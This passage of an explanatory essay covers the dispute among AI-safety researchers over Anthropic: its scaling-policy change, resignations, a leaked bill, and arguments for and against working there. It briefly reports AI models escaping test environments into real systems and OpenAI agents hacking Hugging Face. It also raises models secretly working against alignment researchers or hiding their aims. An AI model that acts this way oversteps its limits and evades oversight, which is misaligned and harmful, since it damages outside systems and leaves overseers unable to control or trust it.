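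These cases show that some organisations funded this way can speak freely. They are weaker evidence about the whole field, because some of the grants are old and outsiders cannot count the reports that evaluators softened or the critics who never received a grant. Moskovitz and Tallinn also agree with much of the criticism, so grantees risk little with either donor by repeating it. Anthropic's employees are likely to be less sympathetic donors, and their money will not start to arrive in large amounts until 2027.

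## Why have former allies broken with Anthropic?

Former allies have broken with Anthropic mainly because they think it now drives the race that its founders meant to make safer. They object to its use of AI to build more powerful AI, and to its decision to drop a promise to stop if its safety measures fell behind. Its lobbying in Washington has also angered people who once saw it as the lab on their side. Two researchers who left in the late summer of 2026 thought their old colleagues' concern about AI was real but was not holding the company back enough.

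### Complaints before 2026

By 2025, critics in effective altruist circles argued that the community had never checked Anthropic against the original reasons for supporting it. At first the company kept its research internal and demonstrated its models cautiously, but it had since moved towards commercial models for Amazon and the military. Critics also accused its leaders of breaking or quietly dropping safety commitments, misleading people who relied on them, and lobbying against strong regulation.

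The Long-Term Benefit Trust was supposed to prevent this sort of drift, but in 2024 it had left a board seat empty, and outsiders could not tell whether it had ever objected to a decision.

One reader who shared the critics' frustration still thought they were too harsh, writing that people outside the labs underestimate how much lab leaders have to handle and how easily a broadly trustworthy leader can overlook something. The same reader admitted that the community had more often erred by trusting Anthropic too readily. Overwork is a reasonable excuse for a late report or a careless remark, but it does not explain Anthropic's deliberate rewrite of its main safety policy in 2026.

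### Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model had such an ability, Anthropic would hold it back until the required safeguards were ready, and if necessary stop training stronger models until then. The promise applied regardless of what other labs did.

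A lab racing its competitors always has a commercial reason to continue, so a rule written in advance can help its leaders resist that pressure when it is strongest. The rule also gave job applicants and donors something more definite to rely on than good intentions.

Version 3 removed the unilateral promise. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes the change as removing a commitment to pause capabilities progress under certain conditions. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, describes it as giving up the commitment to slow or stop when Anthropic cannot provide enough assurance about the risks. If tests cannot rule out that a new model would help a terrorist, a lab bound by a unilateral promise has to wait for better tests or safeguards. Without the promise, it can weigh its uncertainty against its rivals' progress and decide to continue. Anthropic may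 still choose to pause, but it no longer has to if its rivals continue.

Dario Amodei says the company needed the flexibility. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, also publicly defended the change. A serious argument for it is that if one careful lab stops and the others do not, the world gains little time and loses whatever good influence that lab had. Rules written in 2023 also rested on guesses about which abilities would appear first and how well anyone could test for them.

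But Anthropic had strong competitors in 2023 too, and it made the promise anyway. Anyone who joined or supported the company because of that promise can fairly ask what it has learned since that it could not have known then. The change also makes its future promises less believable, because it withdrew this one after it became hard to keep.

Amodei (2026) gives a good reason for binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to withhold it if they see signs of trouble. Without the unilateral promise, outsiders have to rely much more on Anthropic's willingness.

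### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who worked on pretraining, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic when he announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving the industry. He wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly," and said both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines suggested. Coxon thought the labs' safety work was real but too weak for the pressure they were under. In his view, researchers saw the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to develop this kind of technology.

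The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. The public had reason to listen that summer because Anthropic and OpenAI had both admitted, within about a week of each other, that some of their models had escaped from tests and got into real computer systems without permission.

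Sceptics often treat such warnings as advertising for the technology's power, and Coxon denied that his was a "marketing stunt". Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that he also left two months before his stock options were due to vest. With a stock market listing approaching, he had a strong financial reason to wait until November.

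Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded the next day that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence, and that it was unclear whether current work would produce one. The percentage is a personal estimate of something nobody can measure. His statement about the missing plan is better evidence, because he runs the work and has professional reasons to describe it favourably.

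Coxon and Hubinger therefore agreed about much of the danger but disagreed about whether to stay. Their jobs may explain some of the disagreement, because the same view of the risks can be a good reason to leave one job and stay in another. Coxon's pretraining research made models more capable, so by leaving he stopped contributing to the work he feared. If Hubinger left, Anthropic would lose an experienced alignment researcher but would probably keep training models at about the same speed.

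### The leaked bill

Supporters had long hoped that a careful lab at the frontier would press governments for good laws. That hope weakened in October 2026, when the press obtained a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, writes that the lab with the reputation for promoting safety was now on the defensive.

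Critics had two main objections to the bill. It would have overridden significant parts of state law on AI. It would also have required the Commerce Department to go to federal court to block a dangerous model, with a burden of proof they thought was too high.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the text was a basis for discussion and did not contain everything the company wanted. He said Congress should override state AI safety laws only if it passed a very strong national standard, and he promised to revise that part. States would keep a role in areas such as child protection, whistleblowing and a lab's ability to shut down a model. He wanted courts to act quickly on blocking in an emergency but also to guard against abuse of the power. He accepted that the government must be able to meet the test when it needs to.

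Cimino had compared the court process with emergency rules for workplace and chemical hazards. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He argued that the government should therefore take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. He also worried that the government would rely on a lab-chosen evaluator for information about what was happening inside the lab.

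Cimino is right that a government could abuse the power to halt a product, even just by threatening to use it, and Mowshowitz also takes that risk seriously. They disagree about whether the company or the public should bear the risk of a mistake while a judge decides. If officials stop a safe model, the company loses some weeks of sales, but if they cannot stop a dangerous one in time, the public may suffer harm that no later ruling can repair. The draft seemed so out of character because people would expect a company that warns of extinction to accept the lost sales.

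### Nathan Calvin's nine points

Calvin, Encode AI's chief strategy officer, wrote on 19 October that Anthropic's answer was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. He listed nine things the company had done in the past year and asked what kind of organisation it really was. Amodei replied at length on X two days later. His post had more than 800,000 views by the time *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported on it.

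Amodei thanked Calvin and wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not attract harsh criticism almost every day. He then defended six of the nine items and conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of them better, by Mowshowitz's reading:

| | Calvin's point | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic has its own team designing chips | Defends it as ordinary business that predates his call to slow down |
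| 2 | It has made deals for $500 billion of computing power | Same defence |
| 3 | Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | Same defence |
| 4 | It spends huge amounts of computing power on speeding up AI research | Same defence |
| 5 | Version 3 of the RSP drops the unilateral commitments to slow or stop | Defends it as necessary flexibility |
| 6 | A weaker "frontier compliance framework" now supplements the RSP, with no binding rules on using models inside the company | Defends it as necessary flexibility |
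| 7 | Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were due to misconfiguration, then retreated from the claim | Concedes |
| 8 | It commented that "you can't do safety from second place" | Concedes |
| 9 | It circulated the draft bill | Concedes |

The defence of the first four items rests partly on dates. Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress in September 2026, so he can say that earlier spending did not contradict it. That answers a charge of hypocrisy but does little to address worries about speed, because computing power bought before the essay will still train models after it. "Ordinary business" also describes the chip team better than it describes Claude's growing share of AI development. Using AI to build AI may well be normal at a frontier lab by now, but critics fear that practice more than any other and are alarmed that it is becoming normal.

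The reply is weakest on the two policies. A binding commitment is valuable because it limits what a company can do later, so the need for flexibility could justify dropping almost any commitment. Amodei would have a better case if he could show that a particular rule had proved impossible to follow or had made models less safe. The gap on internal use also matters, because a model that stays inside the lab can still escape its test environment or help build a more dangerous successor, and outsiders are less likely to hear about it.

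His concessions vary in substance. The letter to Congress had described the hacking incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", rather than as evidence that Claude had bad goals. That description could have falsely reassured lawmakers, so Anthropic was right to back away from it. His concession on the bill was less substantial, because the company had already promised changes.

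Amodei's concession about "second place" seems to concern the wording more than the idea. In the same reply, he makes the same claim more politely, writing that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" when the company practising it is at the frontier. He also says that much of what Calvin criticises follows from this theory. That is probably true, so Calvin's complaints about computing power and AI-led research would remain even if Anthropic communicated better and made no more mistakes in Washington.

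### What Amodei offered in return

Amodei answered with nine of his own decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. The largest sacrifice was probably delaying the Mythos models. Anthropic had them in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger protection against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence had access. Amodei thought the delay had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

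He also cited Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons, which are so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals use them in sales pitches against the company. Anthropic had detected and blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for such weapons. On policy, he named the company's work on California's AI safety law, SB 53, its support for controls on exports to China, and his own essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The other four items were Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon, its refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control, its detailed safety reports, and the gift of 5% of its shares to the public benefit fund.

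Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly and does not think any of them was a scheme. He suspects that other legitimate considerations, sometimes hidden from the public, forced Anthropic to make several of them. Amodei had anticipated a harsher version of that doubt, noting that a determined critic could find an ulterior motive behind every decision.

The Mythos delay is good evidence that Anthropic will give up sales for safety. The lead it gave up was also valuable, since Anthropic said in October that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. But while a delayed release protects the public from misuse, it may not slow research, because the lab can keep using the model for its own work.

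The share gift is harder to count in Anthropic's favor. It may reduce what other shareholders own, but Anthropic still controls the fund, and giving away money does not make a model safer. Anthropic's support for SB 53 counts for more, because the company backed the bill when AI regulation was unpopular and argued for a tougher version than the one that passed. But that support is in tension with a federal draft that would have overridden parts of the state laws Amodei takes credit for supporting.

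Amodei believes his list "far outweighs" Calvin's, but the two are hard to compare because they mostly concern different dangers. Most of Amodei's best examples are about keeping powerful models away from criminals and hostile governments, while Calvin's are mainly about how fast those models improve and whether anything could make Anthropic stop. A company can excel at preventing misuse and still reach uncontrollable AI too early. Amodei's reply will therefore persuade readers who think misuse is the main danger, but it will seem to barely address the central charge to those who fear a loss of control.

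CA23 also questions whether the strategy behind the reply would work in practice. It interprets Anthropic's plan as racing to the most capable AI it can still control, then pausing and using its lead over rivals for alignment research. CA23 predicts that the lead will be less than a month by then. If so, staying in front would give Anthropic very little of the time that is supposed to justify the race.

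### The protest and Steven Adler's warning

On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters in San Francisco. They demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful ones with little human help. Coxon, who had trained Anthropic's models only months earlier, spoke to them. Coxon's presence is better evidence that former allies had turned against Anthropic than the crowd's size is, because the crowd was small and protest groups had opposed the labs for years.

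Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, went further than the protesters. He told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler knows the field well, having co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, but he didn't name the researchers or say how many hold this view. The opinion makes more sense as a prediction that Anthropic will build superintelligence first than as a claim that it is the most careless lab. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, a fairly careful lab in the lead may be more dangerous than a reckless one that is two years behind.

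Anthropic's spokesperson answered that the company had set out to show "that it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially" and had stayed true to that vision. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Zarkesh published the letter a week after the listing and about three months after resigning from Anthropic. Zarkesh had joined the company in October 2024 to train models to operate computers, and later led a team that built tools for researchers. By the time Zarkesh resigned, Zarkesh was no longer confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed. Hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, safety researchers and journalists strengthened that doubt.

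The letter explains how good intentions could lead a company to race. People who believe their lab is more likely than its rivals to do good will see keeping it ahead as altruistic. Each compromise on safety then seems justified, because refusing it might let someone worse take the lead. Zarkesh became disturbed by how strong a case Anthropic needed before it would risk falling behind.

According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research that makes AI more capable, later planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh arrived more than three years after the company was founded and so must have learned the earliest part of this history from others, but that part fits what investors expected in 2021, when Anthropic told them it would focus on research for the time being.

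Anthropic decided to stop offering business customers "zero data retention", an arrangement under which it keeps no records of their use of its models, but then reversed that decision. Besides the change to the RSP, Zarkesh cites this reversal as a case of safety giving way to competition. Records can help a company detect misuse, though customers have legitimate reasons for wanting none kept.

The letter also argues that Anthropic has an incentive to think badly of its competitors. The more trustworthy OpenAI seems, the weaker Anthropic's reason for racing against it. Zarkesh thinks this has made the company "dogmatic and hawkish" towards both its rivals and China, and has hampered cooperation. Individual employees have a similar bias, because people who see themselves as altruists find it painful to consider that their work may do harm. Zarkesh admits to noticing the full extent of this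 bias only after leaving.

This is the most useful account of the split from a former insider, because it explains how thoughtful people could drift without anyone lying. It is also hard to test, because Anthropic may object to a rival's proposal for slowing down out of self-interest, sound reasoning or both. Zarkesh recognises this, and concedes that OpenAI may have proposed a limit based on perplexity because it would suit OpenAI. Former employees can be biased too, since someone who quit over a company's direction has a reason to keep believing that the direction was bad.

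Zarkesh blames Anthropic for speeding up the race by advancing the frontier, pressuring OpenAI and Google, and helping Chinese labs through distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers. The letter does not estimate how much faster AI has advanced as a result. Zarkesh also gives Anthropic "a great deal of credit" for recent sacrifices, which include bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next large pretraining run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. The pretraining delay addresses the complaint about speed more directly than anything in Amodei's October list.

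Zarkesh thinks Anthropic is now in an "extraordinary position" to improve the course of AI, provided its staff learn to trust competitors enough to agree on a slower pace. The letter does not ask the company to close. Tallinn and Moskovitz had also objected mainly to the race. Other safety researchers look at much the same record and still support Anthropic.

### The founders' distance from effective altruism

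Anthropic's founders have also moved away from some of their old allies. In a 2023 podcast interview, Dario Amodei said he did not consider himself an effective altruist, although he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". Daniela Amodei went further in 2025, telling *Wired* that she was "not the expert on effective altruism", did not identify with the terminology, and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term".

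*With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant* (Shultz, 2026) compares these remarks with the family's history, drawing partly on a New York Times investigation. Dario's involvement goes back to 2008, when he became interested in GiveWell, which Karnofsky co-founded. In 2010 he wrote a guest post for its blog about choosing where to give $10,000, comparing a tuberculosis group with one that vaccinated African children. He and Karnofsky became good friends. On their 2017 wedding website, Daniela and Karnofsky called themselves "excited about effective altruism". Some of Anthropic's other founders were reportedly also drawn to the movement while sharing a house in San Francisco.

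Shultz dislikes effective altruism and thinks the siblings are "full of it". That is too harsh on Dario. A person can use a movement's methods, live with its members and advise its largest funder without calling themselves an effective altruist, and Dario admitted his sympathy in the same interview. Daniela's remarks are harder to reconcile with the record, because the wedding website presented her views as well as her husband's. She may have changed her mind in eight years, but her answer to *Wired* gave no hint of how close she had been to the movement.

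Anthropic's founders had good reasons to distance themselves from effective altruism. Sam Bankman-Fried, the best-known effective altruist and once the company's largest investor, had gone to prison for fraud, and by 2026 the Trump White House was attacking the movement. Anthropic sells to banks and governments, and it gains nothing with them from being associated with effective altruism. Many of its employees seem less worried about the association, and some have reportedly said they will give part of their new wealth to organisations with ties to the movement.

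## Why do other safety researchers still back Anthropic?

Researchers who still back Anthropic argue that a careful company at the frontier can do useful things that no outsider can, and that its rivals would continue if it stopped. They can hold this view without believing that Anthropic is safe. Joe Carlsmith, who explained his reasons when he joined the company in November 2025, thinks the technology it builds has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future.

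### The job Carlsmith took

Carlsmith, a philosopher, previously led a team at Open Philanthropy that studied how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He now works on Claude's constitution, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*. The constitution describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have.

Carlsmith himself raises an objection to the job. Most of the danger may come from AI that disobeys its instructions, in which case better instructions will not help much. Writing a rule against taking over the world is easy, but building a model that reliably obeys it is much harder. Carlsmith has some sympathy for this argument and gives several replies. A model could follow its constitution to the letter and still cause a disaster because the people who wrote it, like King Midas, had asked for the wrong thing. The wording may also affect what a model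 does in the wide grey area between plain obedience and plain disobedience. And a constitution can address other dangers, such as people who try to use AI to seize power.

These replies make it plausible that the work matters, but they do not show that it matters as much as research on getting models to obey at all. If that research fails, a well-written constitution offers little protection. Part of Carlsmith's case is that he suits the job, which needs philosophical skills that few AI researchers have. He had been writing about solving the alignment problem at what he called a high level of abstraction, and he also wanted to see how a frontier lab works in practice. He expected to learn a lot even if he later left.

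### With Anthropic and without it

Carlsmith believes that Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He thinks frontier labs are unusually well placed to take certain useful actions, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to take them. These include studying alignment on the strongest models and publishing the results, showing people examples of frightening AI behaviour, pressing for sound regulation, and eventually putting large numbers of AI systems to work on alignment. He thinks the good from these actions currently outweighs the harm Anthropic does by speeding up AI and intensifying the race. He also feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

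He adds two caveats in footnotes. Without Anthropic, its staff would be doing other work, some of which might be valuable. He is also wary of counting on Anthropic to do good things that would badly hurt the company. The second caveat is a serious weakness in the case for backing Anthropic, because the actions that would help most in a crisis, such as giving up a lead or stopping altogether, would also hurt the company most.

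He partly accepts the complaints about Anthropic's past. There is some evidence that early investors thought the company had committed to staying behind the frontier. He writes that if Anthropic made such a promise and broke it, people should trust its other promises less. But Anthropic did take costly steps to hold back, so he believes its reluctance was genuine at the time, and he thinks benefiting from a sincere intention that later changed is different from breaking a promise. He also thinks it was bad that Anthropic, like OpenAI, once had secret agreements that stopped people from criticising it. Anthropic has since stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones.

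Carlsmith had not looked closely at the complaints that Anthropic was weakening its Responsible Scaling Policy. He thought the changes might have been reasonable but showed the limits of relying on voluntary policies as competition increases. Anthropic's 2026 decision to drop its unilateral promise to pause is closer to what he warned about than to what he hoped for.

### The argument that someone else will build it

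Carlsmith does not believe that Anthropic or anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The most promising plan he knows of depends on alignment turning out to be easier than many people fear, or on weaker AI systems doing the necessary research in time. Those systems might be unreliable or secretly work against the researchers, and the researchers could not try again after a fatal mistake. He also does not think that economic growth or cures for disease justify the present level of risk. In his view, the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else may build it anyway.

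He therefore wants "capability restraint", meaning coordinated and enforceable limits on frontier AI until people understand far better how to make it safe. He thinks a wiser world would not let any company, including Anthropic, try to build superintelligence with today's knowledge. But he doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down alone. One argument for doing so is that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which every lab would be better off if all of them stopped, so each should act as it wants the others to act. Carlsmith replies that this works only if the others reason similarly, and some have indicated that they would continue whatever anyone else did.

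That reply has weakened somewhat since Sam Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI might slow down if its rivals did. The offer is conditional and covers only one lab, but Anthropic now has less reason to assume that restraint would achieve nothing.

Nate Soares of MIRI, who writes on LessWrong as So8res, has no confident view on the argument that it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one can do it more safely than the competition. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility also has a greater one "to do everything in your power to change the circumstances". He thinks Anthropic's leaders have failed to do this. When the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei in September 2026 whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon's resignation. By Soares's account, the closest Amodei came to answering was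 to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

Carlsmith partly agrees. He wrote that he would probably be more explicit than Anthropic about the danger of losing control of AI, and might push harder for regulation. On LessWrong, one reader of his essay wrote that many employees seemed to share his fears but the company's lobbying did not reflect them. Another asked why he had not signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. Several employees of Anthropic and other labs had signed it. Carlsmith said he wanted to think through what kind of public support such a ban should require, and might still sign.

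### May someone work at a company that does harm?

Carlsmith thinks it could be right for him to work at Anthropic even if the company's overall effect is harmful. He accepts that a new employee will usually strengthen whatever an organisation is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful one should expect to do harm. But he thinks a particular job can have the opposite effect. He knows people who work on safety at organisations he considers much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic, and he thinks they are right to do so. He thinks the same of safety researchers at Anthropic, including Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez.

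A job that does good could still be wrong to take if, for instance, it breaks a moral rule against taking part in a dangerous project. Carlsmith also considers whether people should choose as if they were setting a policy for everyone who reasons as they do. If thousands of careful people each joined a lab because one more employee makes little difference, their combined effect could be large. He does not work through these problems in detail and relies on a fairly strong intuition that some of the people he knows are acting rightly.

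That intuition is weak support because it concerns people Carlsmith knows and likes, and a friend's motives are easier to judge than the effect of the friend's work. One critic on the EA Forum thought the essay read like a justification for *not* working at Anthropic and accused Carlsmith of straining to justify taking the job. The charge of bad faith is unfair, since Carlsmith published the arguments against his own decision. The critic's better point was that Carlsmith could have worked against the labs instead, perhaps as a lobbyist or diplomat seeking an international treaty.

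Carlsmith had answered a version of this in his essay, arguing that safety advocates should not put all their effort into restraint, because the time gained is useful only if someone makes progress on safety. People inside labs can also help bring about restraint, for example by providing credible evidence of danger. These are good reasons for some people to work at labs, but they don't show that another person should join. Anthropic already employs so many safety researchers that Carlsmith considers the concentration a real problem. It may encourage groupthink and make people less willing to criticise the company, and he admits that he is adding to it.

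Joe Benton, by contrast, left Anthropic in August 2026 to join METR, and gives his reasons in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). Benton thinks competition pushes every frontier lab to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would hurt them too much. OpenAI had the worse incident that summer, when hundreds of its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, but Benton thinks Anthropic avoided anything so severe partly through luck. If Benton is right about competition, a better safety team at one lab cannot remove the main cause of the danger, whereas an outside evaluator can put pressure on all the labs. METR still depends on labs for access to their models, so it needs sympathetic people inside them.

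### Pay, friends and loyalty

Readers of Carlsmith's essay argued at length about money. One, named Adam, asked why someone who would help shape Claude's behaviour felt comfortable taking shares that could lose a lot of value if he concluded that further training was unsafe. Another said Anthropic offers mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year, though Carlsmith's pay may differ.

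Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real, but that the sum was too large to turn down casually. He might donate some of the money, and he also wanted security, freedom in later career choices and the means to help his family. He decided to accept the shares for now and give them up later if that seemed right. His frankness about his selfish reasons makes the answer more credible, but he is still the one deciding how to handle his own conflict of interest.

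An employee who owned shares doubted that the shares mattered much, and could not recall ever thinking about their value when arguing internally for something that would cost Anthropic money. Another participant objected that people are often unaware of what influences them. Donating the shares would not fully solve the problem, because a donor who wants to do more good also wants the shares to be worth more. Someone else suggested that owning shares may even help employees who call for a costly delay, because they can tell colleagues that they would lose money too.

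Some participants thought friends and colleagues distort judgement more than owning shares does. The employee agreed that social surroundings were a source of bias, along with having a stable, high-status job and being among the few who know what is going on. Carlsmith tried to protect himself by publishing his main views before he joined, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with them. He and Anthropic agreed that he could write freely about AI if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He needs its approval only for writing about his work there.

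*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) shows how personal Anthropic's appeal can be. In late 2022, Ivan Vendrov was leaning towards a short contract at OpenAI when an Anthropic founder invited him to talk. When Vendrov said the government would not act on AI until far too late, the founder told him that serious people in Washington were watching closely, and added, "They trust me." Vendrov later recognised this as the moment he decided to join. He warns that he is recalling a few intense scenes from a junior job. A companion essay, *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (Vendrov, 2026), describes a "fear-greed complex" that paralysed him at the company and that he now finds throughout the San Francisco Bay Area.

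Anthropic's culture may strengthen such loyalties. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report that Amodei leads staff through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks jokingly called "Dario Vision Quests". The Post says these have established a "constellation of beliefs" at the company. Shared beliefs help 5,000 people take safety seriously, but can also make it harder for them to notice when the company is acting in its own interest. Thompson argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026) that because Anthropic believes in its own commitment to safety, it feels free to favour its business aggressively.

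A person with shares and friends at a company can still be right about it, so none of this refutes Carlsmith's arguments. But the insiders who defend Anthropic share many of the same pressures, so their number is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Holden Karnofsky's move

Karnofsky has even closer ties to the company, as he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Before joining Anthropic, he left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he explained that he no longer did much grantmaking and planned to study which AI abilities might increase the risk of a global catastrophe, how to detect them early, and which precautions they would require. A Responsible Scaling Policy has to address the same questions, so working at a lab was a natural next step. Still, given his ties to the company, outsiders can learn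 less about Anthropic from his decision to join than from Carlsmith's.

In an 80,000 Hours interview quoted in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, Rob Wiblin asked Karnofsky what abilities would make Anthropic stop developing more powerful AI. Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, said ability alone would not decide it. If a lab had strong evidence that a very powerful model was not trying to take over, he saw no good reason to pause. If the model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would refuse to take part. Between these cases, where nobody can tell what the model wants, he would ask what a pause could achieve. It might persuade governments and other labs to act, or they might laugh at the "safety doomers" and keep racing.

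This helps explain why Karnofsky defended the removal of Anthropic's unilateral promise to pause. But a lab could stay in the uncertain middle for a long time, especially if a capable model hides its aims. Each lab might then continue because it expects the others to, and the people who would lose most from a pause would be the ones judging whether it would be futile.

### Best available, but not good enough

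Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position between Anthropic's defenders and its harshest critics. In an October 2026 post, he argued that Anthropic could be the best of the available labs and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". He praised its bold stands, unusual governance and relatively strong safety culture, but thought the culture was still inadequate. He also called its models very good, but said this was "not entirely a good thing".

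Evidence supports both halves of this view. CA23, a critic of Anthropic's strategy, grants that the company's models misbehave less in everyday ways than OpenAI's do. METR questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. But Mowshowitz did not think Anthropic's draft AI bill was clearly better than passing nothing. He thought it was a very bad sign that the company offered the bill to Congress as a template, because this suggested it would settle for a compromise he now considered unacceptable.

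His position is easy to accept but gives limited guidance. It helps someone choose between jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI, or decide which lab's model to buy. But a researcher choosing between Anthropic and METR needs to know what they could do at each, and the fact that Anthropic is better than OpenAI doesn't show that.

### How the difficulty of alignment affects the verdict

As Mowshowitz argues, a person's view of Anthropic depends largely on whether care and good management are enough to solve the problem.

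A simple calculation shows why. Suppose Anthropic's existence creates a 30% chance that a careful lab leads the race instead of a careless one, but also makes the race faster:

reduction in risk = 30% × (risk with a careless leader − risk with a careful leader) − added risk from a faster race

The numbers in the table are invented.

| How hard is alignment? | Risk with a careless leader | Risk with a careful leader | Added risk from a faster race | Anthropic's effect on the risk |
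|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 1% | 0.1 points | 0.2 points lower |
| Hard, but careful work can solve it | 40% | 10% | 3 points | 6 points lower |
| Beyond today's methods | 95% | 90% | 3 points | 1.5 points higher |

Anthropic helps most in the middle row, where care makes a large difference. In the last row the danger is far greater, but having a careful lab in front hardly reduces it, so the harm from a faster race outweighs the benefit. Someone who holds the middle row's view could still oppose Anthropic if they thought the faster race added more than nine points of risk.

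In the first row, safety matters less than who ends up controlling powerful AI. CA23 accepts that Anthropic's strategy might be the best one if the risk of misalignment is negligible. It also mentions the argument that people today are not very moral, which might give Anthropic a reason to accumulate power itself. The obvious objection is that the same concern applies to Anthropic's staff. Carlsmith, who worries about both AI-powered dictatorship and misalignment, thinks no private company should be able to impose risks of this size on everyone.

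Carlsmith also shows that someone can believe the risk is high without opposing Anthropic. He considers the existing plans far from adequate, which puts him close to the table's last row, yet he works at the company. The table leaves out the chance of a coordinated halt. If evidence from inside Anthropic makes governments more likely to impose one, the company could do a lot of good even if it can't solve alignment. If its growth and lobbying make a halt less likely, it does more harm than the table suggests. Carlsmith and Soares both want restraint, and much of their disagreement is about which effect is stronger.

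### How many people are in each camp?

The size of each camp is unknown. Surveys that ask effective altruists how much they worry about AI cannot distinguish the two camps, because Carlsmith and the people who protested outside Anthropic's offices are all very worried.

Forum votes are no more reliable. The comment that accused Carlsmith of tying himself in knots had 16 disagree votes and 3 agree votes when the commenter checked, while the essay had 6 and 3. The voters were self-selected, and as another reader pointed out, some may have objected to the accusation about Carlsmith's motives rather than to the view of Anthropic.

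The broadest recent evidence from inside the labs is an Axios investigation based on more than two dozen sources. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) reports that Axios found many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' most powerful models can be safely released. These sources are not a representative sample of either company's staff, and their doubts are not evidence of whether they support their employer. An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may resign, or may stay to argue against releasing it.

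## Would the labs have been built without this support?

OpenAI would have existed without the safety community's money, because it was founded more than a year before Open Philanthropy made its grant. The grant may still have kept it going for several months when it was short of cash. Anthropic depended on the community far more. Most venture capitalists turned it down in 2021, and many of its first employees already worried about AI risk.

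### How large was $30 million to OpenAI?

Comparing the grant with the $1 billion that OpenAI's founders announced in 2015 makes it look misleadingly small, because the $1 billion was never a budget. Greg Brockman and Sam Altman first planned to raise $100 million. According to OpenAI (2024), Elon Musk told them to announce far more "to avoid sounding hopeless" and promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide.

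Elon Musk testified that he gave OpenAI about $38 million, Bloomberg Government reported, which is less than the $100 million he used to claim. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI* (2023) found from tax filings that the non-profit received only $133.2 million in donations from its founding through 2021.

| Compared with | Amount | The grant as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Funding announced in 2015 | $1 billion | 3% |
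| Microsoft's investment in 2019 | about $1 billion | 3% |
| The part of it not paid in cloud credits | about $500 million | 6% |
| All donations through 2021 | $133.2 million | 23% |
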